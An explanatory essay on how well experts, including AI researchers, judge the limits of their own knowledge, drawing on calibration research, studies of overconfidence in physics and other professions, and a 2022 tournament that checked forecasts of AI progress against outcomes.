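# How well researchers know the limits of their understanding of intelligence and AI

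## What it means to know what one does not know

People who study intelligence, in brains or in machines, regularly state the limits of their knowledge, sometimes by putting a number on their confidence and sometimes by saying that nobody has the answer. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, did both in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was "at 90%" on a "country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within ten years. By this he meant large numbers of AI systems working at the level of the best human experts. According to Futurism's *Laud the Claude*, he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times, "We don't know if the models are conscious."

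Such statements can influence decisions, so it matters whether an outsider could check what Amodei said. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that decision-makers already rely on AI forecasting methods that are still in their infancy. Their report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted by language models and checked by people.

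An observer needs a record of many judgments to check a probability such as 90%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that such a probability expresses a degree of belief, so there is no correct figure in reality to compare it with. If a claim that someone held at 70% turns out false, that proves nothing, because 70% leaves room for failure. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 come true, that person is badly overconfident.

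"We don't know" is harder to pin down because it can mean that the speaker lacks the answer, that the whole field lacks it, or that nobody could find it. A colleague with a sound answer would refute the claim about the field. But Amodei added that his company was not sure what it would mean for a model to be conscious, and without agreement on that, nobody can say what would count as a sound answer.

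The terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" help to sort these cases. They were in use in American defence engineering by the late 1960s and became famous when Donald Rumsfeld used them at a Pentagon briefing in 2002. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that a person or field can name. An unknown unknown is a gap that matters and that nobody in a given group has named. The group has to be specified because a problem that no machine-learning researcher has thought of may be well known to neuroscientists. One of Amodei's reasons for stopping at 90% was a known unknown: he was a little unsure whether AI would master tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also held back about 5% because the world is unpredictable, and gave an invasion of Taiwan as one example. That 5% covers trouble in general, including trouble he could not list,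 and its proper size is much harder to argue about.

Philosophers disagree about what ignorance is. *In Defence of the Normative Account of Ignorance* sets out two influential views, one defining ignorance as a lack of knowledge and the other as a lack of true belief. They differ when a belief is true by luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a true belief but arguably no knowledge. A forecaster who predicts the right year for the wrong reasons is in the same position, which is a further reason to look at many forecasts rather than one good one.

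### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Of the claims she holds with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should prove true. She is miscalibrated if only 70% do, because she is overconfident, or if 95% do, because she is underconfident.

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how often someone is right. A person who is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if she claims 50% confidence. Calibration also differs from the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues call "resolution", a term they take from Allan Murphy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

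The Brier score puts these qualities into one number. It is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an expert gives 80% to ten claims and six come true. Each true claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If the expert had said 60% for every claim, the score would have been 0.24. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% for every claim would have scored 0.25, which is better than the expert's 0.28, even though the expert was right more often than wrong.

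Murphy showed that the score splits into parts. For claims of this yes-or-no kind it equals the uncertainty in the claims themselves, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. If c is the share of all claims that came true, the uncertainty is c(1 − c), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calibration error is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of claims at that probability that came true. Resolution is the average squared distance between those shares and c. The same ten claims, with the same six successes, give very different results depending on what the expert says about them:

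| What the expert says | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to all ten | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 50% to all ten | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% to all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% to five (four come true), 40% to five (two come true) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last two experts are equally well calibrated, but only the last one can also tell which claims are shaky. Fully knowing what one does not know requires both abilities.

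Ten claims are a small sample. A perfectly calibrated expert who is 80% confident in each of them will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, by bad luck alone. Luck would not plausibly explain sixty out of a hundred. But this arithmetic assumes that the claims are independent, and claims about AI often are not.

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, describes a case in which a reasonable person is certain to look badly miscalibrated. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws a single coin to toss a hundred times. Before the first toss, the sensible confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but either all hundred will land heads or none will. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who learn each outcome before making the next judgement can always expect to be calibrated.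 Without that feedback, on a set of similar events, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Dozens of forecasts for AI in the 2030s may depend on one question, whether enlarging today's systems will keep working, which Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central disagreement in the field. If so, the forecasts resemble tosses of one coin, and a long list of hits or misses provides less evidence than its length suggests.

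How calibrated a person appears also depends on which claims are chosen. Dorst imagines quizzing someone on a set of claims on which she is calibrated, after secretly removing every true one. None of the remaining claims that she is 80% confident in is true. A critic who collects only the famous failed predictions about AI has made a similar quiz, perhaps unintentionally. Dorst is arguing against the inference from "miscalibrated" to "irrational", and his cases show that it can fail. They are less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on an expert, because an expert misled by the evidence may deserve no blame but still had misplaced confidence.

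### Missing a gap, and professing one that is not there

People can be wrong about their own ignorance in two ways. The familiar one is to miss a real gap in their knowledge, by being sure of something false or by giving a range for a quantity so narrow that the truth falls outside it. The other is to profess ignorance of something that is known, or that a feasible experiment would settle. This second error is easily mistaken for modesty, but the Brier score penalises it too. If nine in ten claims of a certain kind are true, a person who gives each one a probability of 90% receives an average penalty of 0.09, while a person who gives each one 50% receives 0.25. An optimist about AI who never considers that progress might stall makes the first error, as does a sceptic who is certain that it will. Either would make the second by declaring that nobody can say anything about a matter on which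 there is decent evidence.

Sometimes, though, an expert says "I don't know" because they know more than a novice does. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, call this "virtuous ignorance", which means admitting that certain knowledge is out of reach, as opposed to merely lacking it. In their example, a novice may suppose that one can know both the exact position and the exact velocity of a particle, while a physicist who has learned Heisenberg's uncertainty principle will say that one cannot.

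To see whether people recognise this, the three psychologists showed children and adults sixteen questions, each with answers from two self-described experts. One expert gave an exact number, and the other said that a precise answer was not possible. Half the questions had answers that could be found, such as the number of keys on a piano, and half did not, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. On the unanswerable questions, adults picked the expert who admitted ignorance 90% of the time, compared with 74% for children in grades four to six and 28% for kindergarten children. In a second experiment, the researchers first asked how hard the information would be to find. Children aged five to eight recognised that some of it would be very hard to find, but still preferred the expert who gave an exact number.

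Adults could judge these cases easily because they can see without training that nobody has counted the leaves. The public can't check in the same way when an AI researcher says that some property of a model is unknowable, and so may give the researcher undeserved credit for humility. Wording can also affect this credit. *Varieties of Ignorance* describes an experiment in which people took an expert who said "It's unknown" to be more knowledgeable, and more curious, than one who said "It's a mystery". This result concerns listeners' impressions and doesn't show whether the expert was right to plead ignorance.

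Learning does not necessarily make people humbler about what they know. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, tested the old idea that the more one knows, the more one realises one does not know. They asked 380 experts and 401 students in history, medicine, physics and psychology at Swedish universities about their share of "everything there is to know", including things that people may discover only in future. In the study that asked about knowledge directly, experts put their own share at 26% on average, higher than the 16% given by first-year students and the opposite of what the old idea predicts. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much their discipline as a whole had found out, 45% and 48%. The experts were, however, less convinced that science can establish truth with certainty.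 The study could not test whether anyone's percentage was accurate, and it is hard to see how any study could, since nobody has a measure of everything there is to know about physics. Asking experts how ignorant they feel is therefore of limited use unless their answers can be compared with something else.

### Four tests

The most direct method is to compare the probabilities experts state with what happens. This works today for forecasts with short deadlines and clear terms, such as whether a system will reach a given mark on a given test by the end of a year. It does not yet work for most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Many predictions also have vague terms. For example, scoring Amodei's 90% would require deciding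 what counts as a "country of geniuses".

Researchers' forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and, asked on another day, a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Each answer sounds uncertain, but together they imply no chance that AGI first arrives in the decade between, a very confident claim that the researcher probably does not believe. Experts can also be compared with each other. If two experts assess the same long list of claims and one gives each claim 90% while the other gives each 10%, at most one of them is calibrated. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. These checks can reveal errors but cannot show that a forecast is right, since a person can be consistently wrong.

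AI researchers have long published lists of what their systems lack. These lists are dated records of known unknowns, so an old one can be compared with later systems to see which gaps closed, how soon, and whether they were the real obstacles. A current list cannot yet be checked this way. Some critics say that current systems lack causal reasoning and an internal model of the world, and that making them larger will not supply either, but testing existing systems cannot settle what larger ones will do. Any list also omits the gaps that researchers failed to think of.

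The fourth test concerns claims to understand. People who understand a mechanism should be able to predict what will happen when someone interferes with it. If a researcher claims that a certain part of a brain or a model produces a certain ability, others can disable that part and see whether the ability is lost. Such claims can be scored now, unlike claims that yield no prediction, which currently include many statements about machine consciousness.

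### Who counts as an expert on intelligence

All four tests have to be applied to particular people, and several professions study intelligence. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it in humans and animals, machine-learning researchers build systems that show some of it, and philosophers dispute what the word covers. Researchers who compare experts with others have to define an expert, and their definitions are crude. Hansson and colleagues counted anyone with a doctorate in the discipline and conceded that this was "somewhat insufficient". Surveys about the future of AI often go to people who have published papers on it. But the best-informed people are among the hardest to check, because some of the best evidence on current systems, such as companies' internal records of how much AI speeds up their own research, never leaves those companies. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the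 evidence that does come out is from staff with an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes.

Knowing a field is also different from being good at forecasting it. When AGI arrives depends on the technology, but also on investment, chip factories, regulation and war, which training in machine learning gives no special insight into. Amodei's example of what could go wrong was an invasion. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Specialists can misjudge even their own daily work. In a randomised trial from 2025 that the same report cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

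Forecasting seems to be a skill that improves with practice and quick correction. Weather forecasters were the best-calibrated group that Lichtenstein and colleagues found. Most had several years' experience of putting probabilities on events, and they learned within a day or so whether it had rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this experience might explain the result but could not prove it. An AI researcher who makes a prediction for 2035 has to wait until then to learn whether it was right. Superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, have had more practice, but mainly on questions about world affairs that resolved within months, and most have no background in machine learning. Nobody has yet been able to test whether such a record carries over to questions about AGI.

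## Overconfidence among experts in general

Few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates, but other professions have long records of stated confidence that can be checked against the facts. Physicists attach an uncertainty to each measurement, managers give ranges for next year's sales, and psychologists have asked thousands of people factual questions. These records show how far trained people misjudge the limits of their knowledge, and when they do better.

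### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz when she got three. Overplacement means believing without good reason that one is better than one's peers, like a student who guesses that she has the top score when half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure, by giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. People can be overprecise without having a high opinion of themselves. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the students were too sure that they had done badly.

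Overestimation and overplacement often run in opposite directions. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe that others did better, and to underestimate their scores on easy tasks but believe that others did worse. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students on average gave themselves only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

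Their explanation does not depend on vanity or false modesty. Suppose a student expects everyone to score about 5 out of 10. The quiz turns out to be easy, everyone scores 9, and her gut feeling is that she scored 9. Gut feelings can mislead, so she settles on an estimate between 5 and 9. Say differences in quiz difficulty contribute a variance of 2 to scores, each student's own skill or luck contributes 1, and errors in her gut feeling have a variance of 1. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, she should move (2 + 1)/4 of the way from 5 to 9 when estimating her own score, which gives 8. She should move only 2/4 of the way for a classmate's score, which gives 7, because her feeling reflects the difficulty of the quiz but not the classmate's skill or luck. She therefore underestimates her own score by one point but still believes she beat the class. If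 the quiz had been so hard that everyone scored 1, the same reasoning would have given her estimates of 2 for herself and 3 for the others.

Overprecision, or being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, is more persistent than other kinds of overconfidence. Moore and Healy report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce the error, but Moore and Healy found none that made the ranges too wide.

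### Error bars in physics

A physicist who reports a measurement usually adds a standard uncertainty, an estimate of the standard deviation of the possible error. If errors followed a bell curve, the true value would lie within one standard uncertainty of the reported value about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. Estimating the uncertainty takes judgement, because repeating a measurement doesn't reveal a fault in the apparatus or the theory behind it. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the real errors.

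*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports how often a new result fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations away from the old result. This should happen 2% of the time, but it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time. Ranges that should have contained 98% of the new results therefore contained roughly 60% to 90% of them. Errors in the new results may explain some of these large differences, but the new results were generally more precise than the old ones.

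Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment of 1912 measured the charge of the electron. Henrion and Fischhoff recount that his result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same value would have repeated the error. According to Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants*, laboratories often estimate their error from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions, which cannot be used to detect errors that affect every observation. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the errors they had estimated.

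Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked this on a much larger scale, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired up measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 110 ± 4, the gap is 10, the combined uncertainty is 5, and z is 2. The method works even if nobody knows the true value. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than one, two and five times their combined uncertainty.

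| Measurements | z above 1 | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Seven physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

In physics and medicine, small disagreements between results are only somewhat more common than they should be, but very large ones are tens of thousands of times more common. For the physical constants, one would have to allow 7.2 combined uncertainties to cover 95% of the pairs of measurements, when about two should be enough. Physicists seem to judge the everyday scatter in their results quite well, but they fail to allow for rare large errors, which Bailey attributes to mistakes and unknown unknowns. One unknown unknown affected a large particle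 collider near Geneva, where current leaking from the local railway flowed through the vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnetic field. For the collider's first five years, nobody thought that trains could affect measurements of a particle's mass. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory mistakenly reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

Agreement between experts gives limited protection against error. Henrion and Fischhoff mention six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, which suggests that physicists share expectations or methods. His figures for physics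 therefore probably understate physicists' overconfidence.

Some laboratories do much better, but only on certain tasks. Bailey looked separately at six national laboratories with long experience of comparing physical standards, such as those for mass and length. Their results on those standards came much closer to the bell curve. But when they did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, large disagreements were about as common as among other laboratories.

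### Experts and novices on the same questions

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether experts judge uncertainty better than laypeople, which physicists' records don't show. It put the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions concerned the university and half concerned the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This separated the effect of expertise from differences in age or education. For each question, participants gave a low and a high figure and were meant to be 90% sure that the true answer lay between them.

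Experts' ranges contained the correct answer only slightly more often than novices' ranges. When the answer was a percentage, the rates were 44% for experts and 41% for novices, a gap that chance could explain. When the answer was a quantity, such as a number of employees, the rates were 43% and 36%. The second gap was statistically reliable, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect it arose because the novices could not widen their ranges enough for IT figures in the billions.

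The experts did know more than the novices. On the percentage questions, their ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as novices' ranges did. A range contains the truth only if its midpoint is off by no more than half its width. Suppose a novice guesses that 30% to 60% of the university's students came from San Diego, when the true figure was 24%. His midpoint of 45% is off by 21 points, more than half his range's width (15 points), so he misses. An expert who says 28% to 40% is off by only 10 points, but half her range's width is 6 points, so she misses too.

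Forecasters can remain overconfident even as their information improves. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 projections of 1990 US energy demand that the Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, and errors relative to those ranges followed the same pattern in all three years. The department did not state a confidence level for its ranges. If they were meant to contain 68% of outcomes, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter assume, nearly half the outcomes were more than two standard deviations from the forecast.

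McKenzie and colleagues review earlier research that found similar records in other professions. Professionals in advertising, oil and money management gave ranges that were meant to contain the truth 90% or 95% of the time, but typically did so 40% to 60% of the time. When professionals and well-informed amateurs forecast exchange rates, their 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Such errors can be expensive. A leading American manufacturer once planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales, and the factory could not meet the demand.

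Narrow ranges probably develop in several steps. An expert starts from a best guess and widens the range to allow only for the doubts that come to mind. As she learns more, her guess improves and she feels entitled to a narrower range. Her listeners encourage this because a narrow range is more useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the wider range includes the sale price. Listeners can also see immediately how narrow a range is, but may wait years to find out whether it was right, and even then one miss proves little. Experts are therefore rewarded sooner, more often and more reliably for being informative than for being calibrated.

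McKenzie and colleagues found that students underestimated how overconfident experts are. They described the percentage questions to another 136 students, who expected novices' 90% ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, close to the actual 41%. For experts, the students expected 75%, but the actual figure was 44%. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges centred closer to the truth. Those are good reasons to consult experts, but they don't justify trusting their stated 90% confidence.

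### Listing unknowns

If neglected doubts make people overconfident, reminding them to look for doubts should help, and Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) tested this in three studies in *Known Unknowns*. Earlier psychologists had mostly blamed how people handle the evidence they have, since people tend to look for support for the answer they favour. The usual remedy was to ask them why that answer might be wrong. Walters and colleagues suspected that people also pay too little attention to the evidence they lack.

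In the first study, 134 students answered ten general-knowledge questions with two options each and gave their confidence in each answer. For three of the questions, they also listed whatever made them more or less confident, and later rated each item from 1, "completely known", to 7, "completely unknown". Items rated as known tended to be statements of fact, while those rated as unknown tended to mention missing information. Most students listed more known items than unknown ones. On these three questions, confidence averaged 67.4% but only 62.2% of answers were right, so students were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. Overconfidence was about 3.8 percentage points lower for each extra point towards "unknown" in a student's average rating. How strongly the listed reasons favoured the chosen answer did not predict overconfidence. People who already feel unsure may think of more unknowns,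 so this study could not show whether thinking of unknowns lowers confidence or the reverse.

The other two studies were experiments. In Study 2, 254 participants answered eight questions with four options each. One group had no prompt. Another was prompted to write two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected, and a third to write two missing facts that would help them decide. For example, someone asked which of four cars had the largest engine might write that she did not know what one of the models was. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts.

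| Study and prompt | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: none | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Study 2: list unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Study 2: list reasons against | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Study 3: before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| Study 3: while listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |
| Study 3: before listing reasons against | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
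| Study 3: while listing reasons against | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence in both experiments, but in Study 2 almost half of the eight-point improvement came from a rise in correct answers that could have been luck. In that study, listing reasons against one's answer left confidence unchanged but apparently led some people to switch to a better answer. Walters and colleagues describe their own method, listing unknowns, as the more effective of the two. This is true of its effect on confidence in Study 3, and nearly true in Study 2, but the difference in overconfidence between the two methods was not large enough to rule out chance in either experiment.

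Study 3 suggests that listing unknowns reduces overconfidence without making calibrated people much less confident. In the four topics where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, it cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. In the five where they were calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of American states, average underconfidence rose only slightly, from 2.6 to 3.9 points. The difference between these effects falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

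The method can only reveal gaps that a person can recognise. Walters and colleagues imagine an intelligence analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that they need enriched uranium but has not thought about whether Iraq has any, a prompt may remind her. A prompt will not help her if she has never heard of enriched uranium. Experts should therefore gain more than novices, although Walters and colleagues did not test experts in their own fields. The physicists at the collider might conceivably have thought of the trains if someone had pressed them for a list. Millikan would probably not have listed the viscosity of air, because he believed he knew it.

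These experiments also did not show whether listing unknowns would widen the ranges people give for quantities. In a comment appended to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says he thinks that no mathematical correction will fix such ranges consistently, but that some psychological techniques might help a lot. He adds that he does not know this literature very well.

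### Believing that one understands

Walters and colleagues note that people tend to think they understand causal systems, from machines to public policies, in much greater detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this "the illusion of explanatory depth" in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step account of how each one works, and then rate their understanding again. People gave lower ratings after trying to explain the devices.

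Education does not reliably prevent overconfidence. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that more educated people were fairly accurate in judging how well they could explain everyday topics, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. Fisher and Keil think this happens because graduates remember that they once understood a topic but don't notice how much of the detail they have forgotten. The participants were people with degrees rather than working scientists, who may forget less because they use their knowledge daily. But scientists' training also covers much that they never use again.

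Some people claim to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning showed people lists of financial terms that included a few invented ones. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiarity they claimed with the invented terms, even when the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. Warning participants that some terms were invented did not eliminate this link. In another experiment, people whom the researchers had led to feel knowledgeable about geography claimed to recognise more places that did not exist. Feeling like an expert led people to overclaim, and someone can feel that way with or without real expertise. A person could make this mistake by judging a new term by whether it sounds like her subject, without checking what she can recall about it.

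### Whether miscalibration shows bad reasoning

Dorst extends his objection about coins and trick quizzes to ordinary calibration studies, because they do not measure how much confidence people's evidence justifies. He asked several dozen people three questions, including whether Rome or Madrid has more inhabitants and whether the printing press or Machiavelli's *The Prince* came first. Their average confidence was 64%, but they were right 44% of the time. Such questions tend to lead reasonable people to the wrong answer. For example, Rome is famous as an ancient capital, but Madrid has more inhabitants.

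Dorst also argues that rational people should be expected to show the hard-easy effect, the common finding that people are overconfident on hard tests and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Suppose a woman gets 60% of the answers right on one quiz and 90% on another, but cannot tell which quiz is harder. It is sensible for her to be 75% confident throughout. She is 15 points overconfident on the hard quiz and 15 points underconfident on the easy one, although she is calibrated over the two together. If she can partly tell how hard each quiz is, the errors shrink but do not vanish. A psychologist who used only the hard quiz would report that she was overconfident. Moore and Healy observe that the research showing overestimation has tended to use difficult trivia.

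Walters and colleagues addressed this objection in Study 3 by drawing questions at random from a database of 778,169, and participants were still about 5 points overconfident before any prompt. Overconfidence was much higher in Study 2, at 23.5 points, but random sampling may not explain the difference. The number of answer options also differed, and the two-option questions in Study 1, which were not random, gave a similar 5.2 points. The effect of the prompts also suggests that participants' confidence was not fully rational. Listing unknowns gave them no new information about cars or calories, so it should not have helped if they were already making full use of what they knew, yet it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

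Physicists are even harder to excuse on Dorst's grounds. Bailey did not pick quantities because they had been measured badly, and one shared piece of bad luck cannot explain a pattern across thousands of them. Physicists have also known for decades that large disagreements are more common than a bell curve predicts. Yet in most of the fields Bailey studied, the tails for measurements made since 2000 are about as heavy as those for the full record.

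Dorst extends his argument to ranges that are too narrow, and participants' incentives are another reason for caution about those. A commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that most such studies don't give participants an incentive to state the range they really believe. McKenzie's participants gained nothing by being accurate, and some may have given a useful range instead of an honest 90% range, as people do in conversation. If so, the study is weaker evidence of what they believed than it seems. The narrow ranges still matter to anyone who takes the 90% literally, for instance to decide how large a factory to build.

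### Where calibration is good

Some people are close to calibrated over long periods. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), by Don Moore and colleagues, reports on a tournament in which thousands of forecasters predicted hundreds of world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and most of the excess was in the forecasts they were surest of. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Training reduced overconfidence, and forecasters who had both training and teammates were only 1 point too confident.

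The tournament differed from a trivia quiz in several ways. Its questions had deadlines and clear terms, so forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right. The organisers used the Brier score, under which people do best by stating the probability they believe. Some forecasters had training, and all had chosen to spend time forecasting. They also gave probabilities of events, whereas McKenzie's participants gave ranges for quantities, and the form of a question affects overprecision. The benefit of training is clear enough, but the tournament's results don't show how much each of the other differences contributed.

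Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival, like weather forecasters' predictions, are reasonably calibrated. Doctors do not routinely put such estimates into numbers, so seeing many similar cases may help even without formal scoring. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, auditors who received detailed training and a chance to revise their answers gave ranges meant to contain the true account balance 98% of the time, and the ranges did so 93% of the time. But financial analysts, who regularly see company results, still substantially overestimate how fast corporate earnings will grow, so seeing results often is not enough.

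AI research meets some of these conditions. A researcher who changes how a model is trained may learn within days whether the change helped, sooner than researchers in many other sciences would. This can improve her calibration only if she estimated the chance of success beforehand, and machine learning, unlike meteorology, has no custom of recording such estimates. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that there is no way to tell experts who know how much they know from overconfident ones without explicit statements of confidence to compare with experience. Forecasts of a model's score on a specific test come closer to the conditions of the tournament.

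Forecasts of AGI meet almost none of the conditions for good calibration. Their terms are vague, their deadlines are distant, and forecasters have no long series of similar events to practise on. Skill at predicting next year's AI test scores might not carry over to forecasting AGI, just as the national laboratories' skill with mass and length did not carry over to mercury in salmon.

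## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

The fullest record of AI forecasts that can already be checked comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on either a particular threat or dangers to humanity in general. Together they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives to be accurate and to offer arguments that made others more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

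### The tournament of 2022

Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three of the AI questions concerned tests for language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth concerned when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

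| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and AI specialists both expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters more so. On average, the specialists gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts may come from only a few people, however. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's forecasts of AGI dates with the institute, counts only five to nine AI specialists among those who answered the AGI questions.

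Specialists' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters' on climate technology. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Specialists expected more from their own technology than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. The AI results alone therefore do not show that specialists are better judges of the pace of change.

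Participants may have underestimated AI progress partly because they expected little growth in spending on training. Companies have generally improved language models by training them with more computing power, which costs more. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. The research group Epoch AI put it at 34% to 91%. Some participants suspected that they were too cautious. Hadshar reproduces notes on one of the AGI questions in which a team wrote, "The majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI." The team still had to decide how far to adjust its forecast for this possible error.

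Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median, or about third from the bottom in a field of 100.

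Yet individual participants failed to beat two formulas that need no knowledge of the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Until a rare disaster occurs, a formula that gives it no chance will outscore a careful person who gives it 2%. Losing to such a formula over three years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement.

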